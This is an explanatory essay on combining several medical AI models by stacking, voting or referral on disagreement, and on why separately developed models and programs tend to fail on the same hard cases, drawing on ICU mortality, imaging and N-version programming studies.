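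A hospital can measure the spread of the models' predictions before it knows anyone's diagnosis. A large spread proves that the models are making large errors on average, since the ensemble's error can't be below zero. But as Krogh and Vedelsby acknowledged, a small spread doesn't prove that the errors are small, because the models may all be close to the same wrong answer.

### Learning the weights

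Equal weights make little sense if some members are much better than others. Stacking means training a further model to weight and combine the members' scores. That model can favour accurate members and can also ignore a member that adds nothing to the others. The best-known medical example is the Super Learner, which Pirracchio, Petersen and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality prediction in intensive care units with the Super ICU Learner Algorithm*, used to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital. They combined 12 algorithms as follows:

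1. They divided the patients into ten blocks of roughly equal size.
2. They trained each algorithm on nine blocks and used it to predict deaths in the tenth.
3. They repeated this until each block had served once as the tenth, so that every patient had 12 predictions from models that had never seen that patient.
4. They looked for the weights, none negative and all adding up to one, that brought the weighted average of these predictions closest to what had happened.
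5. They retrained all 12 algorithms on all the patients and combined them with those weights.

The combining model must be fitted to patients who were not used to train the member models, because some algorithms nearly memorise their training data. Such an algorithm predicts its own training patients almost perfectly, so weights fitted to those patients would favour it heavily, even if it did badly on new patients. Sollich and Krogh warned that choosing weights on the training set can easily cause this kind of overfitting. The weights can also overfit, so Pirracchio and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten more times, each time on nine-tenths of the patients, and measured its accuracy on the remaining tenth.

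A hospital that buys finished models can't retrain them, but it can use data from its own patients to fit the weights for combining the models' predictions, as long as the vendors did not train on those patients. It will need confirmed diagnoses for the patients, enough of whom must have the disease, and it may have to refit the weights when a vendor updates a model.

The study covered 24,508 patients at a Boston hospital, 12% of whom died. Every algorithm used the 17 variables, including age, blood pressure and type of admission, that make up SAPS-II, a standard severity score. The Super Learner reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for SAPS-II and 0.71 for SOFA, a measure of organ failure that doctors also use to estimate a patient's chance of survival.

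Pirracchio and colleagues achieved half of the ensemble's gain over SAPS-II by refitting SAPS-II to the Boston patients, which raised its AUC to 0.83. The commentary *Predictive analytics* questions whether the remaining difference matters clinically. One of the ensemble's 12 members, a random forest (itself an ensemble of decision trees), had an AUC of 0.88 on its own, the same as the full ensemble.

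Supporters read that tie as a success, since nobody knew beforehand which algorithm would win. Statistical theory supports this reading, because with enough data the Super Learner should do at least as well as its best member, which is more than Krogh and Vedelsby's equation guarantees. When the team grouped the variables into the categories that SAPS-II uses, the random forest fell to 0.81 and a different algorithm came first with 0.85. The Super Learner again matched the best algorithm, even though one of its members, a neural network, was no better than chance. But a hospital could have achieved the same accuracy by testing the 12 algorithms on held-out patients and using only the winner. So although the study is good evidence that stacking is a safe way to choose among models, it is weak evidence that a combination beats the best of them.

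Pirracchio and colleagues also tested the Super Learner on 200 patients in Paris, where its AUC was 0.94. They called its calibration there good because a statistical test found no significant difference between predicted and observed deaths. Yet by their fitted line, patients with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 1%. The sample included only 42 deaths, so neither the AUC nor the 1% estimate is precise. Lorenzoni, Sella and colleagues later applied the method to patients with COVID-19 in *COVID-19 ICU mortality prediction* (2021).

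### Training the same network several times

A developer with one network design and one dataset can still build an ensemble, called a deep ensemble, by training the network several times from different random starting values. The trained networks may fit the training data equally well but give different answers for some new patients.

Averaging networks trained from different random starting points reduces the error due to those starting points, but not the error the networks share. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) extends Krogh and Vedelsby's equation to such interchangeable networks and splits their average error into squared bias, which they all share, and variance, which comes from random differences between them. Suppose each network's score for a certain kind of tumour is on average 10 points too low and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 20 points. The expected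 squared error of one network is 100 + 400 = 500. Averaging four networks whose random errors are independent reduces it to 100 + 400/4 = 200, and no number of networks can bring it below 100.

In medicine, models can share many of their errors. The networks in a deep ensemble all learn from the same hospitals, scanners and annotators' mistakes. Further variety usually has to come from other developers' models, and critics doubt that even those differ enough.

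Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *When are ensembles really effective?* that a majority vote cannot lower the networks' average error rate by more than the rate at which a typical pair of them disagrees. If the networks misdiagnose 10% of patients on average, and a typical pair disagrees on 4%, the vote will misdiagnose at least 6%, however many networks take part.

Theisen and colleagues then tested several kinds of ensemble on standard image, text and chemical data and on one set of thyroid records. Ensembles gained much less when their networks were large enough to fit the training data perfectly, as modern networks often are. The team also adapted 25 copies of a language model to seven tasks. On every task, the copies disagreed with each other less often than they erred on average, and voting helped little. Random forests gained much more, because their trees still disagreed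 even after fitting the training data. Extra copies of a large network may therefore add little accuracy, though few of these tests involved medical data.

A developer can estimate a large ensemble's error without training the whole ensemble. In *How many classifiers do we need?*, Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024) used three members to predict the error of much larger ensembles, and the predictions were fairly accurate on image data.

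### A guarantee that needs no independence

A majority vote's error rate is never more than twice the average error rate of the models voting, however their errors overlap. Supporters can therefore cite this guarantee without assuming that the errors are independent, an assumption critics dispute. The guarantee holds because the vote can be wrong only when at least half of the models are wrong. Suppose three models each misdiagnose 100 of 1,000 patients, making 300 mistakes in total. Each wrong vote requires at least two of those mistakes, so the vote can be wrong for at most 150 patients.

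In the worst case, a majority vote is wrong more often than the models it combines. This happens if, among 1,000 patients, models A and B are both wrong on 50, B and C on another 50, and A and C on a third 50. Each model then has an error rate of 10%, but the majority vote has an error rate of 15%. For an odd number of models m with average error rate p below one half, Bax gives the exact upper limit on the vote's error rate as 2p(1 − 1/(m + 1)). This limit is 1.5 times the average error rate for three models and 1.8 times for nine, and it approaches twice the average as the number of models grows.

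Ensembles rarely do worse than their average member in practice. Theisen and colleagues call an ensemble competent if, roughly, a majority of its models, whether narrow or large, is wrong no more often than a minority of similar size. They prove that a competent ensemble is never worse than its average member. Nearly all the ensembles they tested were competent, and the two exceptions, both on small text datasets, missed the condition only slightly.

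The factor-of-two guarantee is still weak for medical use. It allows a group of models that each miss 10% of cancers to miss almost 20% when combined, and it sets no limit for models that miss half or more. It also compares the vote with the average model, although a hospital could use the best one instead. The Stockholm bleeding detectors missed 39%, 36% and 10% of bleeds, an average of 28%. A majority vote of the three is guaranteed to miss no more than about 42%, which gives a hospital little reason to choose the vote over the third product alone.

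When a hospital applies the bound to overall accuracy, the vote can satisfy it and still miss every patient who has the disease. If 1% of patients have the disease and the members are wrong about 1% of patients on average, the bound allows the vote to be wrong about nearly 2%, and missing every ill patient would account for only 1%. Calculating the bound also requires the members' error rates on the hospital's own patients, which a buyer seldom has.

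## The case for acting only when the models agree

A majority vote or an average gives an answer for every patient, including those on whom the models sharply disagree. Supporters of a more cautious approach, referral on disagreement, think this discards a useful warning that the case is difficult. They would accept the models' answer when the models agree and send the other cases to a clinician. *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), which combined two models, calls disagreement a "fallback strategy" for getting ambiguous cases to an expert. Disagreements between the two models often involved subtle signs, such as a slightly enlarged heart, that one detected and the other missed.

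The idea that a classifier may decline to answer is much older than today's models. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace it to papers Chow published in 1957 and 1970.

### From two answers to one decision

In a hospital, referral on disagreement would work like this:

1. Each model reads the same scan or record without seeing the other models' answers.
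2. Software compares the answers.
3. If they match, the shared answer stands without a clinician's review.
4. If they differ, a clinician decides.
5. The hospital records each model's answer, the clinician's decision and, once known, the true diagnosis.

The models have to work separately in the first step. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) warns that when language models discuss a case, a model that merely restates an earlier interpretation adds little support for it.

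The last step is difficult because clinicians see only the referred cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that learn the right answer only for cases they refer. A hospital in that position would learn a lot about cases where its models disagreed but almost nothing about cases where they agreed on a wrong answer. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls an error in an accepted case a "silent" failure. To find such errors, clinicians must also check a random sample of accepted cases.

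Two figures describe how well the rule works. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself, and the error rate among accepted cases is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Neither means much alone, since a system can keep its error rate low by accepting only the easiest cases.

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that accepting only unanimous answers can eliminate errors in one situation. Their system consults every candidate rule that fits the training data perfectly, and they assume that one of these rules is always right. Any unanimous answer must then be correct, because that rule also gave it. No hospital can assume that one of its models is perfect, so the error rate among unanimous answers depends on how often the models all make the same mistake.

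### Why more agreement can mean less safety

Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong for 10% of patients. If their errors are independent, both are right for 81% of patients (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong for 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They therefore agree for 82% of patients, and 1.2% of the agreed answers are wrong (1/82). The hospital refers the other 18% of patients.

Now suppose half of each model's errors are shared. Both models are wrong about 5% of patients, and each is wrong alone about another 5%. Both are right about the other 85%. They agree on 90% of patients, but 5.6% of the agreed answers are wrong (5/90).

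| Overlap in errors | Both right | Both wrong | Referred | Coverage | Error rate among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 1% | 18% | 82% | 1.2% |
| Half shared | 85% | 5% | 10% | 90% | 5.6% |
| All shared | 90% | 10% | 0% | 100% | 10% |

A system that acts only when two models agree can become less safe as they agree more often. If each model is wrong with probability e and both are wrong with probability s, coverage is 1 − 2e + 2s, and the error rate among accepted cases is s divided by coverage. If s rises while e stays the same, the system refers fewer patients and makes more mistakes.

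A hospital can measure coverage immediately, but coverage does not show whether the rule is safe. Two models would also agree on 90% of patients if each were wrong on about 5.3% of them and their errors were independent. Only 0.3% of the agreed answers would then be wrong, about one-eighteenth of the rate when half the errors are shared. The two fracture detectors described earlier agreed on about 90% of X-rays, and about 7% of their agreed answers were wrong, which is closer to the rate with shared errors.

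Even a perfect clinician cannot correct shared errors, because those cases never reach the clinician. If half the errors are shared, at least 5% of all patients get a wrong answer. With independent errors the minimum is 1%, and a clinician who is wrong about 10% of the referred cases adds 1.8 percentage points, for a total of 2.8%. A majority vote among three independent models has the same error rate, because the clinician in effect casts the deciding third vote.

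Adding models makes agreement rarer and, if their errors are independent, more reliable. Three independent models that are each wrong 10% of the time all agree on 73% of patients, and only 0.14% of those answers are wrong. Agreement is also more reliable when a question has more than two possible answers, since two models that are both wrong may choose different wrong answers, which triggers a referral.

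### Why positives and negatives need separate error rates

When a disease is rare, one error rate for all accepted cases can be very misleading. In the earlier population of 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, two models with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would give these results:

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed negatives | 8,020, of whom 1 is ill | 8,420, of whom 5 are ill |
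| Agreed positives | 180, of whom 99 are healthy | 580, of whom 495 are healthy |
| Referred | 1,800, of whom 18 are ill | 1,000, of whom 10 are ill |
| Error rate, all accepted cases | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Error rate, agreed negatives | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| Error rate, agreed positives | 55% | 85% |

Even with independent errors, more than half of the agreed positives are false alarms, so a hospital might accept agreed negatives but ask a clinician to confirm every agreed positive. This would add only 180 reviews to the 1,800 referrals. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) also found that the reliability of agreement depended heavily on the answer when they paired small language models to sort patients' messages by urgency. When two models agreed on self-care, they were right more than 90% of the time, but when they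 agreed that a clinician should review the message urgently, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

A system can have high overall accuracy and a low error rate among people the models agree are healthy, even if it misses every ill person it decides about. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) therefore uses separate error rates for ill and healthy people, counting only those who receive a decision.

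Rava and Gang also offer a method for keeping both rates within chosen limits. It puts two thresholds on a score, which could be the average score of an ensemble. Patients above the upper threshold count as positive, those below the lower one count as negative, and those in between go to a clinician. The method sets the thresholds using patients with known diagnoses whose data were not used in training, and aims to refer as few people as possible. Both limits then hold with a high probability that the user chooses, even if the disease later becomes more or less common. But the guarantee assumes that the distribution of scores stays the same among ill patients and among healthy ones. A new make of mammography machine could break that assumption, as the Swiss screening results suggest. Rava and Gang tested the method on data about reoffending and credit defaults, not on patients.

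Checking agreed negatives after deployment is harder still. In the example with 10,000 people, about one agreed negative in 8,000 is ill if the models' errors are independent, and about one in 1,700 if half are shared. A hospital that checked 1,000 agreed negatives would most likely find no missed cases either way, so it could not distinguish between the two situations.

### What referral costs

The most obvious drawback is the time clinicians spend on referred cases. If the models' errors are independent, clinicians in the example review 1,800 referred people to find 18 who are ill. That is one in 100, the same as in the whole population, because these two models are as likely to disagree about an ill person as about a healthy one. Their disagreement shows that they are unreliable on the case, but not whether the person is ill. Referral rates can also be much higher than 18%. Zhou and Li's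 pairs of models disagreed on 32% to 43% of messages.

Breast screening gives some idea of the workload, although the disagreements there are between a person and a model. Many programmes have two people read each mammogram and send disputed cases to arbitration. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* estimates that replacing one reader with AI would raise the arbitration rate from 3.3% to 12.3%. It still projects a 30% to 45% fall in total workload, even if arbitration takes up to four times as long as an ordinary reading. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, AI halved the number of human readings and raised arbitrations by 53%, and estimated reading time fell by 40%. These savings are large partly because two people had been reading every mammogram, so a hospital where one doctor reads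 each scan has less time to save.

Referral also causes delay. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* treats referred cases as a queue, so the downside of sending one more patient to a clinician depends on how many are already waiting. A rule that works well on a quiet day could delay urgent scans on a busy one.

The referred cases are also likely to be harder than average, as Zhou and Li point out, so a clinician's usual accuracy is a poor guide to how well referral will work. The referral itself may affect the decision. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians left more patients untreated when told that a model had declined to answer.

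A less drastic option is to keep a clinician on every case and use agreement between the models to direct the clinician's attention. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, ran five additional models alongside a commercial detector of brain bleeds on 2,919 head scans. All five agreed with the product on only 55% of the scans. A positive result from the product triggered a low-confidence warning if two or fewer of the five models agreed with it, but a negative result triggered one only if none of them agreed.

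Even with that stricter condition, warnings about negative results were of little use when bleeds were rare. At a prevalence of 5%, accuracy would have improved by 0.41% in relative terms if radiologists had corrected every error these warnings flagged, and the false-alarm rate was 1.4%. Under the same assumption, warnings about positive results would have improved accuracy by 38%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%.

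Disagreement between models should also be compared with warning signs that are easier to obtain, such as a single model's own confidence. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) tested a related signal, disagreement between images of the same patient. The system accepted predictions for 731 patients, and 67 of those predictions were wrong whether it used the model's confidence alone or added that signal. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) ran one language model five times on each case. The consistency of the model's diagnoses separated right from wrong answers much better than the probabilities it assigned to its own words, but measuring consistency required five full consultations per patient. Neither study compared separately trained models, so a hospital would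 have to test whether a second model is worth its cost.

### Showing doctors the disagreement

In *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* (2026), Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane argue that doctors should see what each model proposed, because voting can discard a correct diagnosis that only one or two models suggest, especially if the disease is rare or largely confined to one region. They regard some biases as specialisation, since a model trained mainly on one population may recognise diseases that others overlook.

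An invented example used to illustrate MEDLEY is a 45-year-old man of Middle Eastern origin with chest pain, fatigue and intermittent fever. Four models suggest four different diagnoses: viral myocarditis, pericarditis, an anxiety disorder and familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited inflammatory disease. A vote would have no winner, and a system that showed only one answer might omit the inherited disease. MEDLEY would show the doctor all four, with notes on how each model was trained.

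In MEDLEY, several different models first analyse the same patient in parallel. Software then groups their answers and links them to each model's known background and limitations. Finally, the doctor sees the consensus alongside the diagnoses that fewer models proposed. In a demonstration with more than 30 language models, a diagnosis counted as primary if at least 30% of the models proposed it, as an alternative if 10% to 29% did, and as a minority view if fewer than 10% did.

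The demonstration only weakly supports the idea of regional specialisation. European models mentioned familial Mediterranean fever an average of 2.0 times each, compared with 5.6 times for US models. A doctor who trusted the European models more because of their origin would have been misled. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge this result and suggest that the choice of training data matters more than where a model comes from. However, they had little documentation of that data, so they inferred the models' biases largely from the answers the models gave.

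One objection is that so many opinions would overwhelm a busy doctor. One case in the demonstration produced 58 alternative diagnoses. Abtahi and colleagues accept that too much information can impair decisions and propose three remedies. The opening screen would show only the consensus and how uncertain it is, and the doctor could expand it to see the other diagnoses. The system would keep the full display for cases where the models disagree substantially. It would also group diagnoses that mean the same thing and summarise the disagreement visually.

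These remedies make the display manageable but bring MEDLEY closer to the voting systems its developers criticise. A doctor who doesn't expand the opening screen sees little more than the winner of a vote. Like referral on disagreement, the simplified display depends on strong agreement being trustworthy. In Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), Abtahi says that agreement among independent models with different training "carries genuine evidential weight". But in the demonstration case titled "Wilson's Disease", 90% of the models agreed on a primary diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder. If the title names the underlying disease, the simplified display would have left the correct answer off the opening screen.

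Abtahi and colleagues state that MEDLEY is a demonstration, not a validated clinical tool. They used only invented written cases and did not measure diagnostic accuracy, patient safety or usefulness to doctors. Abtahi told Karolinska Institutet that the next steps include comparing doctors who use MEDLEY with doctors who use a single model or no AI, and finding out when the display becomes too much to take in.

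## The case that separately trained models fail together

Pooling and referral both work best when models make mistakes about different patients. Sceptics doubt that developing models separately achieves this, because some cases are hard for everyone. If they are right, a vote will remove far fewer errors than formulas that assume independent errors predict. Their best-known evidence predates medical AI and comes from software engineers trying to protect aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors from programming mistakes.

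### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system compares the outputs or takes a majority vote. Engineers were using pairs of programs this way by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310's flap control system disconnected itself if its two programs' outputs differed by more than a set amount, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed. Both designs resemble referring a case to a clinician when models disagree, except that the system switches to a safe state instead. Neither design helps when both programs make the same mistake.

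In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson statistically tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar reflections, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered out shared faults.

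Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of cases, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

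Voting still helped. According to figures in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40 cases per million, compared with 700 for a single program, roughly a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one case per million, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

The programs contained 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. For example, when three points lie on a straight line, the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees, but several programmers checked for only one of the two. One affected program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attribute this error to a poor grasp of geometry, not to an unclear specification. All the shared faults they had analysed occurred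 at both universities, so the faults did not come from one teacher or one group of friends. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the shared mistakes.

Programs that shared a fault did not always fail on the same cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but causes errors at a computer's limited precision. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently unrelated mistakes caused failures on the same inputs, because certain inputs were difficult in several parts of the problem. Two medical models could likewise reason quite differently and still fail on the same patients.

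### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming at UCLA, rejected the experiment, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that students working without a prescribed method had produced a casual imitation of the technique, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for different solutions. They also said their own, more disciplined experiments had found very few identical faults.

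Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments had also used students and that, wherever UCLA had published failure rates, its programs were less reliable than their own. Knight and Leveson's own specification was short because it left the choice of algorithm to the programmer. UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many algorithms, which made the programs more alike. Most importantly, the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same cases. Different faults can also make programs fail on the same cases, as the Virginia and Irvine programs showed.

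Joseph also objected that two wrong programs defeat a vote only if they give the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that reaches no majority has also failed, because it was supposed to provide an answer. The objection does not apply to a yes-or-no diagnosis, because two models that are wrong about the same patient must have given the same answer.

The critics also argued that better development would have prevented most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson called this an untested conjecture. They had shown that independence failed for one problem, and they did not claim that N-version programming was useless.

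Later experiments mostly supported Knight and Leveson. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) studied 20 versions of an aerospace program by 60 programmers at four universities. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that voting among three of these programs reduced failures, on average, by a factor of only four compared with a single program. (Figures in Knight and Leveson's reply, which drew on an earlier report of the same experiment, imply a factor of 30.) In another experiment, which used the stricter process that the critics recommended, programmers made fewer similar mistakes. Voting among three programs there reduced failures, on average, by a factor of about 13, or 58 if the voting system could also correct the programs as they ran.

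Bishop gives a reason why the missile problem may have exaggerated the overlap. The program combines many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition changes the result only if all the others are false. Unrelated errors in two programs therefore tend to show up on the same cases. Bishop estimates that this effect can multiply coincident failures by ten or even a hundred. The later aerospace programs had little scope for this effect, but shared failures still limited what voting could achieve.

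*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. Twenty-three AI models wrote programs from the original specification, using five coding tools and three programming languages between them. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

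Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. They had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several AI companies, so varying the language or the company did not prevent it.

Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is useful because average failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a vote of three. Sceptics can reply that if failures had been independent, the average vote would have failed less than once in a million cases. Instead, about a third of the possible votes repeated the shared mistake and failed on roughly 416 cases each, while the rest never failed. None of the programs written with one of the tools, OpenAI's Codex, failed, so choosing that tool would have worked better than voting.

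The size of these effects does not carry over directly to medicine. The students' programs were wrong on fewer than one case in a thousand, which left room for coincident failures to be ten times as common as chance predicts. For two medical models that each misclassify 10% of patients, a tenfold excess would mean they shared every mistake.

### How hard cases link the errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained mathematically why programs developed separately do not fail independently. Their argument assumes only that some cases are harder than others, even if the developers never copy from or communicate with each other.

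Imagine all the models that developers might train for a task. For each patient x, let θ(x) be the share of those models that would get the patient wrong. If a hospital picks two of the models at random, each errs on patient x with probability θ(x), so both do with probability θ(x)². Over all patients, the probability that both are wrong is the average of θ(x)². The average of a squared quantity always equals the square of its average plus its variance, which gives:

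P(both wrong) = (mean θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate of shared errors that independence predicts, and the second depends on how much difficulty varies between patients. Because variance is never negative, two models picked in this way will on average err together at least as often as independent ones, and exactly as often only if every patient is equally difficult. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, stress that the two programs are developed independently and also fail independently on any single case. Their failures are correlated only across a mixture of easy and hard cases.

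Suppose the average error rate is 10%. If every patient is equally difficult, the variance is zero and both models are wrong about 1% of patients. Now suppose that no model is wrong about four-fifths of patients, and half of all models are wrong about each of the rest. The average error rate is still 10%, but both models are wrong about 0.2 × 0.5² = 5% of patients. This matches the formula, since the variance is 0.04 and 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If one model is wrong about a patient, the chance that the other is also wrong is 50%, compared with 10% when every patient is equally difficult.

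The same reasoning gives the error rate of a majority vote. In every row of this table, a single model is wrong about 10% of patients:

| Where the errors fall | Two models both wrong | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 9 wrong | Majority of 25 wrong | Limit for very many models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients equally difficult | 1% | 2.8% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| A quarter of patients defeat 40% of models | 4% | 8.8% | 6.7% | 3.8% | 0% |
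| A fifth of patients defeat 50% of models | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A sixth of patients defeat 60% of models | 6% | 10.8% | 12.2% | 14.1% | 16.7% |

In the third row, voting does not help, however many models take part. In the fourth it does harm, as it did with the subtle cancers in the earlier example. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting cannot raise the average error rate if no case is misdiagnosed by more than half of the possible models. A hospital therefore needs to know whether most models get a particular group of patients wrong, as well as how accurate the models are on average.

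Even when voting helps, a buyer who assumes independence will expect too much from it. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which a single program fails on two cases in 10,000 and no case makes more than a tenth of programs fail. Five programs would bring the failure rate of a vote below one in a billion if they failed independently, but it would take 17 because the cases vary in difficulty.

The numbers in that example and in the table are invented. Popov and Littlewood describe the model as essentially conceptual, because the variance of θ is hard to estimate. The model also assumes that a hospital draws its AI models at random from one population, but a hospital might instead pick models it expects to differ.

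Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to cover that choice. Suppose one model comes from method A and the other from method B, with difficulties θA and θB. Then:

P(both wrong) = mean θA × mean θB + covariance of θA and θB

If patients who are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independence predicts. For example, if method A errs half the time on one fifth of patients and method B errs half the time on a different fifth, the two are never wrong together. Bishop describes a real pair of such faults in two nuclear reactor programs. One fault could only produce a false "1" and the other only a false "0", so the two programs never gave the same wrong answer.

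This is the best theoretical reply to the sceptics, but it requires methods whose difficult cases differ, and buying models from different companies does not guarantee that. Popov and Littlewood add that some kinds of testing, such as checking versions against each other, can make each version more reliable but also make the versions more alike. Tuning medical models from different developers on the same public test could have the same effect.

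### Why adding models stops helping

Correlation also limits what an average can do. Suppose each of N models is right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, give the variance of the share of models that are right:

variance = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

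If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance falls towards zero as N grows. If they are correlated, the variance levels off at p(1 − p)ρ. When ρ is 0.5, nine models reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent models would, and no number of models can reduce it more than two independent models would.

A variance that levels off doesn't prove that the majority will keep making mistakes. In the second row of the table above, the error correlation is 0.33, yet the majority's error rate falls to zero because fewer than half of the models get any given patient wrong. In the third row, the correlation is 0.44 and the majority never improves. Converting a correlation into an error rate requires an assumption about how difficulty varies across patients.

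Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that difficulty follows a bell curve. In their common-factor model, each model has a hidden score for each patient:

hidden score = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

U is the same for every model and is low when the patient is difficult. ξ is different for each model and independent of the rest. Both follow the standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model gets the patient wrong if its hidden score falls below Φ⁻¹(ε), the cut-off that gives each model an error rate of ε. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

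In a very large committee, the individual parts cancel out and only U matters. The majority is wrong whenever √ρ × U is below the cut-off, which happens with probability:

error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ)

For an error rate ε of 10%, Φ⁻¹(ε) is −1.28. If ρ is 0.5, dividing by √0.5 gives −1.81, and a standard normal variable is below −1.81 3.5% of the time.

| Hidden correlation ρ | Correlation between observed errors | Two models both wrong | Error floor for an unlimited committee |
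|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 5.6% | 7.6% |

The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the models' hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between their observed errors. Confusing the two makes an ensemble look much safer than it is. A hospital that measured an error correlation of 0.25 and used it as ρ would calculate a floor of 0.5%, when the correct figure is 3.5%. The two fracture detectors described earlier had an observed error correlation of about 0.64 on injured patients, which would mean a correlation above 0.8 between their hidden scores.

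Turkmen and colleagues prove that no method of combining the models' yes-or-no answers can beat this floor if the models are equally accurate and equally correlated, "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, and errors do not depend on which is correct. Most diseases are rare, so "yes" is usually correct less often than "no". A hospital can still miss fewer cases by requiring fewer "yes" votes for a diagnosis, but this will cause more false alarms.

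The bell curve is an assumption, but it fitted one set of medical data well. Turkmen and colleagues gave 12 language models yes-or-no versions of medical exam questions and found an average hidden correlation of 0.55. The fitted bell-curve model closely reproduced how often several language models were wrong at once. The hidden correlation was about 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same family and about 0.4 to 0.5 between models from the different families that their method combined. Mixing families therefore lowered the error floor but did not remove it.

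### What medical models have in common

The shared errors that are hardest to remove come from the disease itself. Some breast cancers do not show on a mammogram, so every model that reads only mammograms will miss them. Others are visible but look like normal tissue or a harmless condition. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ, the probability that a randomly chosen model fails on a given case, is close to 1 for these patients, and adding more models of the same kind cannot help. Bishop similarly argues that when all versions of a piece of software rely on the same flawed requirements, it may be better to add a safety system that works differently. The medical equivalent would be an ultrasound or MRI scan, which gives the next reader new information.

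Models also learn from the same examples. Labelled medical images are expensive, so many research groups rely on a few public collections, such as the well-known ChestX-ray14, which contains about 112,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. If a collection has few children or few cases of a rare disease, models trained on it are likely to perform poorly on the same patients, even if separate teams developed them.

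Many developers also start from a network that someone else has trained, often on ordinary photographs, and adapt it to medical images. This saves data and computing time, but two products built on the same network can inherit the same weaknesses. Yang and colleagues argue that the votes of language models are not independent either, because the models often share training data and biases and so can repeat the same wrong explanation.

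Mistakes in the reference labels are harder to detect. Software extracted the ChestX-ray14 labels from radiologists' reports, as it did for the labels in Wang and Li's test of six models, so there is the same risk of omissions. If such mistakes follow a pattern, every model trained on the labels can learn it.

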